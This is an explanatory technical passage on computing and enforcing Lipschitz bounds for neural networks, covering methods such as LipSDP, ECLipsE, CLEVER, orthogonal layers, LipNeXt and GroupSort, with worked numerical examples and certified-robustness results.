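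Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It sets $G_0=W$ and repeatedly computes $G_{k+1}=G_k^\top G_k$, which squares every singular value. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is never smaller than the largest singular value. After $k$ steps this gives

$$\|W\|\le\|G_k\|_F^{\,1/2^k}.$$

For the matrix above, the bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083 after zero, one and two steps. Two steps of power iteration give a lower bound of 6.7078, so the norm lies between 6.7078 and 6.7083. For a matrix of rank $r$, the bound after $k$ steps is too large by a factor of at most $r^{1/2^{k+1}}$. For a rank of 1,000, the excess is at most about 0.3% after ten steps. Each step takes more computation than a step of power iteration, because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector. Implementations also have to rescale $G_k$ repeatedly to prevent overflow,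 and the guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, but computers make rounding errors.

### Convolutions

A convolution has few weights but acts as a very large matrix $W$. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but on a 32 × 32 image its matrix has 65,536 rows and 65,536 columns, or about 4.3 billion entries. Power iteration can avoid building this matrix because it needs only the product $W^\top Wx$. Scaman and Virmaux note that this product is the gradient of $\tfrac12\|f(x)-f(0)\|^2$, where $f$ is the layer, so standard deep learning software can compute it with one forward and one backward pass.

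The Fourier transform is a more direct method if the filter wraps around at the edges of the image. It splits the large matrix into a separate 64 × 64 matrix for each of the 1,024 frequencies on the image grid, and the layer's spectral norm is the largest spectral norm among these small matrices. Gram iteration can then bound each of their norms from above.

Many networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping the filter around, and the same calculation can underestimate their layers' norms. For example, consider the one-dimensional filter (−1, 2, −1) on a row of three pixels. It multiplies a wave of frequency $\omega$ by $2-2\cos\omega$. With wrapping, only the frequencies 0 and $\pm2\pi/3$ fit on three pixels, so the norm is 3, but with zero padding it is $2+\sqrt2\approx3.41$.

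The zero-padded matrix is a Toeplitz matrix, meaning each of its diagonals is constant. By Toeplitz theory, its norm is at most the largest multiplier over all frequencies, including those that don't fit the grid. Here that bound is 4 for rows of any length, and it is nearly exact for longer rows, since the true norm on 32 pixels is 3.99. The same argument applies to images with many channels, with a small matrix at each frequency instead of a single multiplier. In that case, a guarantee based on a finite grid of frequencies must allow for the gaps between grid points.

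### Semidefinite programming

Exact layer norms don't make the product bound tight, because the slack comes from treating the layers separately. LipSDP, the method that Fazlyab and colleagues introduced, analyses them together. It relies on an inequality for the activation function. Suppose two inputs differ by $\Delta x$. Let $\Delta v_i$ be the resulting difference in what neuron $i$ receives and $\Delta z_i$ the difference in what it outputs. The slope of ReLU between any two points is between 0 and 1, so $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, and therefore

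$$\Delta z_i\,(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0.$$

The product bound uses only the weaker fact that $|\Delta z_i|\le|\Delta v_i|$, which would also allow a neuron's output to fall when its input rises.

For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest $\rho$, together with multipliers $\lambda_i\ge0$, for which

$$\rho\|\Delta x\|^2-\|W_2\Delta z\|^2\ \ge\ 2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\Delta z_i(\Delta v_i-\Delta z_i),\qquad \Delta v=W_1\Delta x,$$

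holds for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $\Delta z$. In the real network, the right-hand side is never negative. The left-hand side is then never negative either, so $\|W_2\Delta z\|$, the change in the output, is at most $\sqrt\rho\,\|\Delta x\|$. The bound on the Lipschitz constant is $\sqrt\rho$.

For the two-layer example at the start, $\rho=1$ works with $\lambda_1=\tfrac14$ and $\lambda_2=4$. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives

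$$\big(\Delta x_1-\tfrac12\Delta z_1\big)^2+\big(\Delta x_2-2\Delta z_2\big)^2,$$

which cannot be negative. LipSDP therefore finds the exact constant, 1, where the product bound gives 4.

In general, the condition is that a certain matrix has no negative eigenvalues. Its entries depend linearly on $\rho$ and the multipliers, so finding the smallest $\rho$ is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that standard solvers can solve to its global minimum. Each hidden layer in a deeper network adds one sum of activation terms, and the matrix grows to cover the input and every hidden neuron.

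Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three variants. LipSDP-Neuron has one multiplier per hidden neuron, and LipSDP-Layer saves time by using one per layer. LipSDP-Network adds multipliers for pairs of neurons and was meant to be the most accurate, but *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) shows that it is wrong, with a counterexample in which it accepts arbitrarily small bounds for a function that is not constant.

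The pairwise version is invalid because it assumes that the slope inequality also holds for differences between neurons. Suppose the input of an active ReLU neuron rises by 1, so its output rises by 1. The input of an inactive neuron rises by 2 without activating it, so its output doesn't change. The first neuron's input rises less than the second's, but its output rises more, which violates the inequality. Only the variants with a separate multiplier for each neuron or each layer give valid bounds.

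On networks with five hidden layers trained on MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and the other methods that Fazlyab and colleagues compared. Computation time rises quickly with network size. For a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took 5 seconds with 500 neurons and 12 minutes with 3,000. Deep networks can be split into blocks, with LipSDP applied to each block and the resulting bounds multiplied. This makes a 500-layer network feasible but reintroduces some of the looseness of the product bound. Convolutional networks first have to be unrolled into full matrices, which are very large.

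Later methods compute the same bound more efficiently. In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) used the fact that most blocks of the LipSDP matrix are zero to replace the one large constraint with an equivalent set of smaller ones. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) describes EP-LipSDP, which turns the program into an eigenvalue problem with the same optimum. Even so, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes LipSDP-based methods as generally much less scalable than the product bound. This is one reason to design networks for which the product bound is tight.

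### Solving one layer at a time

The LipSDP matrix links each layer only to its neighbours. ECLipsE uses this structure to work through the network from input to output. It starts with $X_0=I$, the identity matrix, and at layer $i$ chooses a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_i$ of multipliers and computes

$$X_i=\Lambda_i-\tfrac14\,\Lambda_iW_iX_{i-1}^{-1}W_i^\top\Lambda_i.$$

The matrix $X_i$ holds all the information the method uses about the first $i$ layers. To choose $\Lambda_i$, ECLipsE solves a small semidefinite program that involves only $X_{i-1}$ and the weights of layers $i$ and $i+1$. The number of these programs grows in proportion to depth. For a network with $N$ layers, the bound is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of $W_NX_{N-1}^{-1}W_N^\top$. A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, uses a single multiplier per layer and computes it from a formula instead of solving a program.

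ECLipsE makes each choice using no information from beyond the next layer and never revises it, so its bound can be looser than the joint optimum that LipSDP finds. The table compares the methods on the two-layer example and on a random ReLU network with 20 layers of 40 neurons. The figures for the random network come from *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025).

| Method | Bound, two-layer example | Bound, 20-layer network | Time, 20-layer network |
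|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4 | 5,187 | – |
| ECLipsE-Fast | 2.87 | 50.8 | 0.03 s |
| LipSDP-Layer | 2.13 | 10.9 | 32 s |
| ECLipsE | 1 | 10.6 | 23 s |
| LipSDP-Neuron | 1 | 3.2 | 51 s |

ECLipsE-Fast removes most of the product bound's slack on the deeper network in a few hundredths of a second. ECLipsE's bounds seem to come close to LipSDP's mainly for shallow networks, although *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* calls them nearly as tight. In Xu and Sivaranjani's tests with 40 neurons per layer, ECLipsE's bound was 1.3 times LipSDP-Neuron's at 5 layers and 4.2 times at 25.

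The computation LipSDP needs seems to grow roughly with the cube of depth, although Xu and Sivaranjani say it grows exponentially. In their own timings, LipSDP-Neuron took 7 seconds at 10 layers and 98 at 25, which fits the polynomial-time guarantee stated in *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*. Cubic growth is still a serious limitation. On networks with 30 or more layers of 60 to 120 neurons, LipSDP took more than the one hour allowed unless Xu and Sivaranjani split the network, while ECLipsE-Fast handled 70 layers of 120 neurons in about half a second.

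### Bounds that hold near one input

These bounds apply to the whole input space. Xu and Sivaranjani's own method, ECLipsE-Gen-Local, bounds the Lipschitz constant within a ball around a chosen input. It takes the weights, the biases, the centre of the ball and its radius. At each layer, it does the following:

1. It uses the current $X_{i-1}$ to bound how fast the input to each neuron can change as the network's input moves.
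2. It multiplies this rate by the radius, which gives a range of possible values around the neuron's value at the centre.
3. It narrows the neuron's range of slopes to those that occur within these values.
4. It chooses the multipliers with the narrower slopes and moves on to the next layer.

For example, suppose the input to a ReLU neuron is 0.8 at the centre of the ball and changes at a rate of at most 3, and the ball's radius is 0.1. The input then stays between 0.5 and 1.1, so the neuron is active throughout the ball and its slope is exactly 1. If the input stayed negative, the slope would be 0. The more neurons whose slopes the method can determine this way, the closer the network is to a linear function within the ball.

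A local bound can become exact when the ball is small enough. Xu and Sivaranjani tested a random 30-layer network with 128 neurons per layer and a product bound of 31 billion. The most accurate variant gave a local bound of about 940,000 at radius 1 and 0.009 at radius 1/25. At radius 1/3,125 the bound was 0.0015, which matched the norm of the Jacobian at the centre, the lowest value a valid bound can have.

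The gains on trained networks were much smaller. Xu and Sivaranjani trained two MNIST classifiers, one ordinarily and one with an added penalty on the size of the Jacobian. Each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons and at least 98% test accuracy. For each of 20 test images, they computed certified radii for the penalised network from local bounds at eight ball sizes and kept the largest. The mean radius was 0.0122, which is 6.14 times the 0.0020 obtained with the product bound of 236.

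Most of this improvement did not depend on local information. At a ball radius of 1/2, the bound was 60.0 for all 20 images, so the position of the ball made no difference. That bound is already 3.9 times smaller than the product bound, and using smaller balls reduced it only by a further factor of about 1.6. Tsuzuku and colleagues had found the same pattern on their small network.

A mean radius of 0.0122 is still very small. It guarantees that the prediction stays the same if one pixel changes by three of its 255 steps, but not if it changes by four. Under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 limit of 0.5, about forty times that radius, the network's failure rate was only 4.25%. PGD may miss some successful attacks, but it is unlikely to miss enough to explain the whole difference, so the certificates probably understate the network's robustness considerably.

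The penalised network had lower bounds than the ordinary one and also failed less often under attack. At a ball radius of 1/2, the local bound was 78.7 for the ordinary network and 60.0 for the penalised one, and at 1/256 the averages were 17.5 and 7.4. Under attacks of size 0.5, the ordinary network's failure rate was 9.65%, more than twice that of the penalised network. This comparison covers only two networks, but Fazlyab and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with other training methods. Their MNIST networks trained against PGD attacks, or with a method based on linear programming, had lower LipSDP bounds than networks with ordinary training.

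### Estimating the constant from sampled gradients

The CLEVER score (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness) avoids these computations by sampling. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the 2018 paper that extended the local guarantee to ReLU networks, introduced the score as an estimate of the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

For an input $x$ with predicted class $c$ and a rival class $j$, the method draws many batches of random points from a ball of radius $R$ around $x$. It computes the gradient norm of the lead $F_c-F_j$ at each point and records the largest norm in each batch. The true maximum over the ball is probably higher than any recorded value. The method estimates it using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in samples. It fits a reverse Weibull distribution, which has a finite upper end, to the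 batch maxima and uses that upper end as its estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The score is the lead at $x$ divided by this estimate, capped at $R$.

CLEVER needs only gradients, so it works on networks too large for semidefinite programming. But the fitted upper end is a statistical estimate, and Fazlyab and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. If the estimate is too low, the score overstates the network's robustness.

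Ian Goodfellow argued in 2018 that an estimate of a lower bound on the attack distance is not itself a lower bound. He also showed that gradient masking can make the estimate far too high. In gradient masking, a network's gradients are close to zero at almost every point even though small changes to the input can flip its prediction. This can happen, for example, if the network rounds its inputs to a few levels before processing them.

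A strictly rounded function falls outside CLEVER's assumptions because it has jumps and so no finite Lipschitz constant, but a continuous function can cause the same failure. Suppose the lead stays at 1 up to a distance of 0.1 from $x$, then falls steadily to −1 across a band one billionth wide, so the steepest slope is two billion. Random samples will almost certainly all miss the band. The sampled gradients will then all be zero, and CLEVER will return its maximum score, $R$, however large $R$ is, even though an attack succeeds just beyond 0.1.

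## Building layers whose Lipschitz constant is known

Designers can avoid much of the looseness of the product bound by fixing each layer's Lipschitz constant before training. They usually build a 1-Lipschitz network, in which every layer has a constant of at most 1, so the product bound is 1 whatever the weights are.

That bound is always valid, but it can still be loose. Dividing the layers diag(2, ½) and diag(½, 2) from the previous section by their spectral norm of 2 gives diag(1, ¼) and diag(¼, 1). Each layer now has norm 1, so the product bound is also 1. But each layer shrinks a different entry to a quarter, so together they shrink every vector by a factor of four. The product bound is therefore four times too large, as it was before the division.

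Orthogonal layers remove the slack in the product bound. A square matrix is orthogonal if $W^\top W=I$, which means $\|Wx\|=\|x\|$ for every $x$. A product of orthogonal matrices is itself orthogonal, so a chain of such layers also preserves the length of every vector, and the product bound is exact. A layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve every length, but its singular values can still all equal 1.

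Restricting the weights to orthogonal matrices rules out fewer functions than it might seem. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) considered networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 at almost every input. They proved that one can replace each weight matrix in such a network with a matrix whose singular values are all 1, without changing the function. Real classifiers rarely meet the gradient condition, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

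### Mapping free parameters to a constrained matrix

Most methods keep an unconstrained parameter matrix $\theta$ and compute the layer's weights from it with a fixed formula. Gradient descent can change $\theta$ freely because the formula returns an acceptable matrix for every $\theta$ (with rare exceptions, such as a singular matrix that a formula has to invert). The table applies seven formulas to the matrix from the first section,

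$$\theta=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\4&5\end{pmatrix},$$

whose singular values are $\sqrt{45}$ and $\sqrt5$. In the table, $A=\theta-\theta^\top$.

| Method | Formula for $W$ | Result | Singular values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation | $\theta/\lVert\theta\rVert$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0\\0.60&0.75\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, ⅓ |
| AOL rescaling | $\theta D^{-1/2}$, with $D_{ii}=\sum_j\lvert(\theta^\top\theta)_{ij}\rvert$ | $\begin{pmatrix}0.45&0\\0.60&0.75\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, ⅓ |
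| Björck iteration | limit of $W_{k+1}=W_k\big(I+\tfrac12(I-W_k^\top W_k)\big)$ | $\frac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2&-1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 |
| Cholesky | $\theta L^{-\top}$, with $\theta^\top\theta=LL^\top$ | $\frac15\begin{pmatrix}3&-4\\4&3\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 |
| Cayley transform | $(I-A)(I+A)^{-1}$ | $\frac1{17}\begin{pmatrix}-15&8\\-8&-15\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 |
| Matrix exponential | $I+A+\tfrac12A^2+\tfrac16A^3+\dots$ | $\begin{pmatrix}-0.65&0.76\\-0.76&-0.65\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 |
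| Block reflector (BRO) | $I-2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, with $V=\begin{pmatrix}3\\4\end{pmatrix}$ | $\frac1{25}\begin{pmatrix}7&-24\\-24&-7\end{pmatrix}$ | 1, 1 |

The Cayley result is easy to check by hand. Both columns have length 1 because $15^2+8^2=17^2$, and they are perpendicular because $-15\cdot8+8\cdot15=0$.

Spectral normalisation controls only the largest singular value, whereas AOL (Almost-Orthogonal Layer) scales each column separately. The diagonal entries of $D-\theta^\top\theta$ are large enough to rule out negative eigenvalues, so $\|\theta D^{-1/2}x\|\le\|x\|$ and the layer is 1-Lipschitz. The two methods agree in the table because both columns of $\theta$ have length 5. They differ on diag(2, ½), where AOL returns the identity and spectral normalisation returns diag(1, ¼).

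AOL can weaken the signal passing through a deep network at the start of training. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025), in *1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications*, analysed plain ReLU networks with random initial parameters. After AOL's rescaling, the variance of each weight is at most $1/d$ for a layer with $d$ outputs. Starting with larger parameters doesn't help because the rescaling cancels the change. If the layers are square and the biases are zero, the variance of the signal at least halves with every layer, so after 20 layers less than a millionth of it remains. Training evidently corrects part of this, since *LipNeXt* notes that AOL layers end up close to orthogonal.

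Björck iteration keeps the singular vectors of $\theta$ and changes each singular value $\sigma$ to $(3\sigma-\sigma^3)/2$. If we first divide $\theta$ by its norm, the singular values are 1 and ⅓. Five steps then raise the smaller one to 0.48, 0.67, 0.85, 0.97 and 0.999. No step raises a singular value above 1, so stopping early leaves a layer that is not quite orthogonal but still 1-Lipschitz. Anil and colleagues ran two or three steps per pass during training and 15 or more at the end.

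The limit is the orthogonal matrix closest to $\theta$. LOT (layer-wise orthogonal training) computes this matrix using the formula $\theta(\theta^\top\theta)^{-1/2}$, with Newton's method for the matrix square root. Lai and colleagues found that this computation can fail when $\theta$ is close to singular, even in 64-bit arithmetic. With a standard random initialisation, it produced a layer that was not orthogonal.

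The Cayley transform and the exponential both use only the matrix $A$, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that $A^\top=-A$. The exponential $\exp(A)$ is therefore orthogonal, because its transpose is $\exp(-A)$, which is also its inverse. In two dimensions it is a rotation, in this example by 4 radians.

Truncating the series breaks the guarantee. For a rotation by $a$ radians, the sum of the first three terms, $I+A+\tfrac12A^2$, has singular values of $\sqrt{1+a^4/4}$ instead of 1. This is about 8.1 when $a=4$, but only about one part in 80,000 above 1 when $a=0.1$.

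A block reflector reverses every vector in the space spanned by the columns of $V$ and leaves every perpendicular vector unchanged. Computing its matrix $W$ takes no iteration and, if $V$ has $n$ columns, only the inverse of an $n\times n$ matrix. However, $W$ is always symmetric, so a single BRO layer cannot be a quarter turn, although two in sequence can. $V$ must have fewer columns than rows, because otherwise $W$ is $-I$. In experiments by Lai and colleagues, deep networks of BRO layers were about as expressive as networks of LOT layers or of layers based on the matrix exponential.

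### Convolutions

Making the small filter of a convolution orthogonal does not make the map on the whole image orthogonal, so one group of methods computes a new filter that takes the whole map into account. Spectral normalisation estimates the norm of the full convolution by power iteration and divides the filter by it. AOL replaces the product $\theta^\top\theta$ with a convolution of the filter with its own transpose.

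BCOP (Block Convolution Orthogonal Parameterisation) assembles a $k\times k$ filter from $2k-1$ small matrices, each made orthogonal by Björck iteration. Its building block splits the channels at every pixel into two perpendicular parts and shifts one part by one pixel. The shift doesn't change the total length, so the assembled convolution is orthogonal.

SOC (Skew Orthogonal Convolution) applies the exponential series with convolutions in place of matrix products. It adds up the image, its convolution with $A$, half the convolution of that result with $A$, and so on. Brau and colleagues point out that SOC has to repeat this for each new input because it never computes a filter that it could store. SOC also has to cut the series off after finitely many terms, and according to Lai and colleagues, earlier work found SOC layers that were not 1-Lipschitz for this reason.

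The other group uses the Fourier transform to split a wrap-around convolution into small matrices, one per frequency, and works with those. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (2021) applies the Cayley formula to each matrix, with conjugate transposes in place of transposes, and proves that the result is an orthogonal convolution with real weights. LOT and BRO also orthogonalize convolutions one frequency at a time.

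The resulting filters are as large as the image, so networks keep the multiplication in frequency space. This requires a Fourier transform and its inverse in every layer, during both training and prediction. Wrapping also mixes opposite edges of the image. BRO reduces this mixing by surrounding the image with zeros and cropping the output. Cropping may slightly reduce the output's norm but never increases it, so the layer stays 1-Lipschitz.

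### Moving along the set of orthogonal matrices

Every formula in the table is part of the network, so training has to evaluate it in each forward pass and differentiate through it in each backward pass. The LipNeXt architecture avoids this computation by starting with orthogonal weight matrices and using an optimiser that keeps them orthogonal.

Let $X$ be the current weight matrix and $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to it. An ordinary step $X-\eta G$, with learning rate $\eta$, would generally leave the orthogonal set. LipNeXt first removes the part of the gradient that would change the lengths of the columns or the angles between them:

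$$P=G-X\,\frac{X^\top G+G^\top X}{2}.$$

It then multiplies $X$ by an exponential, written here with a constant factor absorbed into $\eta$:

$$X\leftarrow X\exp(-\eta X^\top P).$$

The matrix $X^\top P$ equals $(X^\top G-G^\top X)/2$, which is skew-symmetric. Its exponential is therefore orthogonal, and so is the new $X$. As an example, let

$$X=I,\qquad G=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \eta=0.1.$$

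The ordinary step gives a matrix with columns (0.9, 0) and (−0.2, 0.9), which are neither perpendicular nor of length 1. The projected gradient has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the exponential step rotates the identity by 0.1 radians. LipNeXt combines the exponential step with Adam, a standard optimiser that uses running averages of past gradients.

Computing a full matrix exponential at every step would be slow, but large networks train with small learning rates, so the exponent is usually close to zero and a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt stops at the quadratic term if the exponent's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, at the cubic term below 0.25 and at the quartic term below 1. It computes the full exponential only for larger norms. SOC cannot use this shortcut because it applies the exponential to the parameters themselves, which need not be small.

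The errors still accumulate because quadratic truncation never lowers the singular values. In two dimensions, a step at the 0.05 threshold raises them by about two parts in ten million. LipNeXt therefore computes the singular value decomposition $X=U\Sigma V^\top$ at the end of each epoch (one pass through the training data) and resets $X$ to $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix.

LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a technique that stabilises training by regularly moving the weights halfway back to where they were several steps earlier. The average of two orthogonal matrices may not be orthogonal; for example, the average of $I$ and $-I$ is zero. So LipNeXt instead adds up the exponents of the intervening steps and applies half of the sum to the older matrix. Leaving out either the reset or Lookahead lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about a percentage point.

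This works for ordinary square matrices. Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent update for the filter of a convolution, and LipNeXt avoids the problem by using no convolutions. It multiplies the vector of channels at each pixel by an orthogonal matrix $R$, shifts some of the channels by one pixel and multiplies by $R^\top$. By default, a sixteenth of the channels move in each of the four directions and the rest stay where they are. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite one, so the shift only reorders the numbers and preserves the length of the vector they form. Without the shift, $R^\top$ would undo $R$ and the output would equal the input.

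*LipNeXt* justifies the shift with a theorem about single-channel convolutions that wrap around at the image's edges. Such a convolution preserves length only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the image and possibly flip its sign. The theorem holds when the filter is small compared with the image, a condition its statement omits. Without that condition it can fail. On a row of three pixels, for example, the filter (⅔, ⅔, −⅓) also preserves length. In one dimension, a length-preserving filter must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If a small filter had two or more non-zero entries, shifting it so that its first non-zero entry lined up with its last would leave only one non-zero product, so the two copies could not be perpendicular.

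After the shift, each block multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, adds a bias and applies an activation. It also adds a learned value for each position to its input, since the shift alone does not indicate a pixel's position. The last stage replaces each channel with the Euclidean length of its values across the image, which is also 1-Lipschitz. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 85.0% with the default amount of shifting, 62.2% with no shift and 79.0% with every channel shifted. With no Fourier transforms and no formula to differentiate through, LipNeXt has reached two billion parameters.

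### Residual layers

Many modern networks use residual blocks, which output $x+F(x)$, the input plus a learned correction. By the triangle inequality, the Lipschitz constant of a block is at most $1+L_F$, where $L_F$ is the constant of $F$. Even if $L_F=1$, the product bound for fifty blocks is $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$. The bound $1+L_F$ covers the worst case, in which a change in $x$ changes $F(x)$ in the same direction. If $F(x)=-x$, the two changes cancel and the block always outputs zero, but the bound is still 2.

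The Convex Potential Layer (CPL) makes the correction oppose the input:

$$x\mapsto x-\frac{2}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\theta^\top\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x+b).$$

This is 1-Lipschitz for every non-zero $\theta$. To see why, let two inputs differ by $\Delta x$, let $\Delta v=\theta\Delta x$ be the difference before the ReLU and let $\Delta z$ be the difference after it. The squared distance between the two outputs is

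$$\|\Delta x\|^2-\frac{4}{\|\theta\|^2}\,\Delta v\cdot\Delta z+\frac{4}{\|\theta\|^4}\,\|\theta^\top\Delta z\|^2.$$

The last term is at most $4\|\Delta z\|^2/\|\theta\|^2$. The slope inequality behind LipSDP gives $\|\Delta z\|^2\le\Delta v\cdot\Delta z$, so the last term never exceeds the one subtracted before it, and the outputs are no further apart than the inputs. In one dimension, with $\theta=1$ and $b=0$, the layer computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$.

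The SDP-based Lipschitz Layer (SLL) replaces the single factor $2/\|\theta\|^2$ with a separate factor for each hidden neuron, based on the same column sums as AOL. The proof still applies, and the layer needs no power iteration. The Sandwich layer, which is not residual, is built so that every setting of its parameters satisfies the LipSDP condition itself.

LiResNet, an architecture from 2023, makes the residual block linear by moving the activation outside it. The block then computes $x+Wx=(I+W)x$, which has Lipschitz constant $\|I+W\|$. For $W=-\tfrac12I$ this constant is ½, whereas the triangle inequality gives a bound of 1.5. As *LipNeXt* describes, LiResNet estimates each block's norm by power iteration and penalises the product of these norms during training, rather than fixing the constant in advance.

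### Activations and the absolute value

The function $|x|$ is 1-Lipschitz, and a ReLU network can compute it exactly as $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. But the network's weight matrices are the column (1, −1) and the row (1, 1), each with spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product bound on its Lipschitz constant is 2.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the two layers of the network for $|x|$ have norms 1 and 2, and no other choice of weights gives a product bound below 2. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) proved this for ReLU networks of any depth in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*. They added the total change in a function's slope along a line to the absolute slopes at both ends. This sum is 2 for the function $x$ and 4 for $|x|$, whose slope changes from −1 to 1. ReLU cannot increase the sum, and a network with product bound $k$ has a sum of at most $2k$,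 so $|x|$ requires $k\ge2$. Functions that oscillate require a larger $k$, and no network with a finite product bound can represent $\sin x$ on the whole line.

Huster and colleagues extend the result to the spectral norm by assuming that it never exceeds the ℓ∞ operator norm. This is false, because the column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ operator norm of 1 and a spectral norm of $\sqrt2$. Deeper ReLU networks can compute $|x|$ with a product of spectral norms below 2. For example, a network can multiply $x$ by the column (0.545, −0.839), apply a ReLU, repeat three times a 30-degree anticlockwise rotation followed by a ReLU, and output the second entry. All the matrices have spectral norm 1 and the output is $0.545|x|$, so scaling it up to $|x|$ gives a product bound of about 1.84.

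Anil and colleagues proved that a ReLU network whose layers have spectral norms of at most 1 can have a gradient of length 1 at almost every input only if the network is linear. No layer in such a network can lengthen the gradient as it passes back, and ReLU removes the part that belongs to inactive neurons. For the gradient to reach the input with length 1 almost everywhere, every neuron that affects the output must therefore be active almost everywhere. The ReLUs then do nothing, so the network is linear. The same holds for any 1-Lipschitz activation that acts on each entry separately and never decreases.

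Anil and colleagues also measured how much this matters for functions more complicated than $|x|$. They trained 1-Lipschitz networks to maximize the difference in average output between two distributions, on problems where the largest achievable difference is 1. The optimal function is a cone, which has slope 1 almost everywhere. ReLU networks with three layers reached 0.51 in 128 input dimensions. In 512 dimensions, even seven-layer networks reached only 0.49.

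Their remedy is GroupSort, an activation that divides the entries into groups and sorts each group by size. At almost every input this only reorders the entries, so the gradient keeps its length. With groups of two it is called MaxMin or MinMax, since it outputs the larger and the smaller of each pair. A MaxMin network can compute absolute value with two linear layers. The first layer produces $(x,-x)/\sqrt2$, sorting gives $(|x|,-|x|)/\sqrt2$, and the second layer subtracts the second entry from the first and divides by $\sqrt2$. Both layers have norm 1, so the product bound is also 1. On the two cone problems above, MaxMin networks reached 0.87 and 0.88. Sorting all the entries at once reached 1.00 on both, but Anil and colleagues found that this was often harder to train.

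LipNeXt uses a simpler activation, β-Abs, which takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. With β = ½ it can reproduce MaxMin, because

$$\max(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac12\big(x_1+x_2+|x_1-x_2|\big),$$

and an orthogonal matrix can compute the scaled sum and difference. The default in LipNeXt is β = ¾.

### Which functions 1-Lipschitz networks can approximate

GroupSort removes the known obstacle, but that doesn't guarantee that networks using it can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. Anil and colleagues proved that they can if the weights after the first layer satisfy a constraint on the ℓ∞ operator norm. The proof places two networks side by side so that a final sort can return the larger of their outputs. This step fails with spectral norms, because stacking two matrices of norm 1 that act on the same input can give a matrix of norm $\sqrt2$. Anil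 and colleagues left the spectral norm case open.

*Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb, 2025) settled the question for residual networks with ReLU activations. Its layers have the same form as CPL layers, but their step size can be smaller. A single such layer can reproduce MaxMin. With $\theta=(-1,1)/\sqrt2$ and no bias, when $x_2>x_1$ the layer subtracts $(x_1-x_2,\,x_2-x_1)$ from the input, which swaps the two entries. Otherwise it leaves them unchanged. The limitation of ReLU therefore applies to plain stacks of norm-constrained layers, but not to networks with residual connections of this form.

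Murari and colleagues prove two versions of the result for functions with a single output on a closed and bounded set of inputs. The first puts no limit on width, depth or the norm of the first linear map. The norms of the layers therefore do not guarantee that a network in this class is 1-Lipschitz, so this has to be required of the network as a whole. The theorem does not cover practical implementations, which limit the first map to norm 1.

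The second version is 1-Lipschitz by construction and needs only $d+3$ neurons per layer for $d$ inputs. Any piecewise linear function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions, so the network carries a copy of the input from layer to layer, computes one linear piece at a time and keeps the running minimum and maximum in the remaining three neurons. Linear maps with their own norm constraints separate the residual layers.

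These theorems describe what a network can express with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. They also cover only networks with one output, which is enough for a two-class score. According to Brau and colleagues, the general case of several outputs is still open for the ℓ2 norm.

### Attention

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, process a sequence of vectors called tokens. In an attention layer, each token's output is a weighted average over all tokens, and the weights depend on dot products between tokens. If the rows of $x$ are the tokens and $d$ is their dimension, the layer computes

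$$\mathrm{softmax}\Big(\frac{xW_QW_K^\top x^\top}{\sqrt d}\Big)\,xW_V.$$

The input appears three times, and no finite Lipschitz constant covers all inputs. A small case shows why. Let there be two tokens that are single numbers $a$ and $b$, and let all the weight matrices equal 1. The first output is

$$b+(a-b)\,s\big(a(a-b)\big),$$

where $s$ is the sigmoid function. At $a=0$, the slope of this output with respect to $a$ is $\tfrac12+\tfrac14b^2$. It is 25.5 for $b=10$ and about 2,500 for $b=100$. A small change in $a$ shifts the attention from one token to the other, and the effect on the output grows with the distance between them.

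Several replacements for dot-product attention have a finite Lipschitz constant. One uses the negative squared distance between transformed tokens, although its bound grows with sequence length. LipsFormer, a transformer from 2023, uses a scaled cosine similarity. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides each token by its standard deviation and so becomes arbitrarily steep as that deviation approaches zero.

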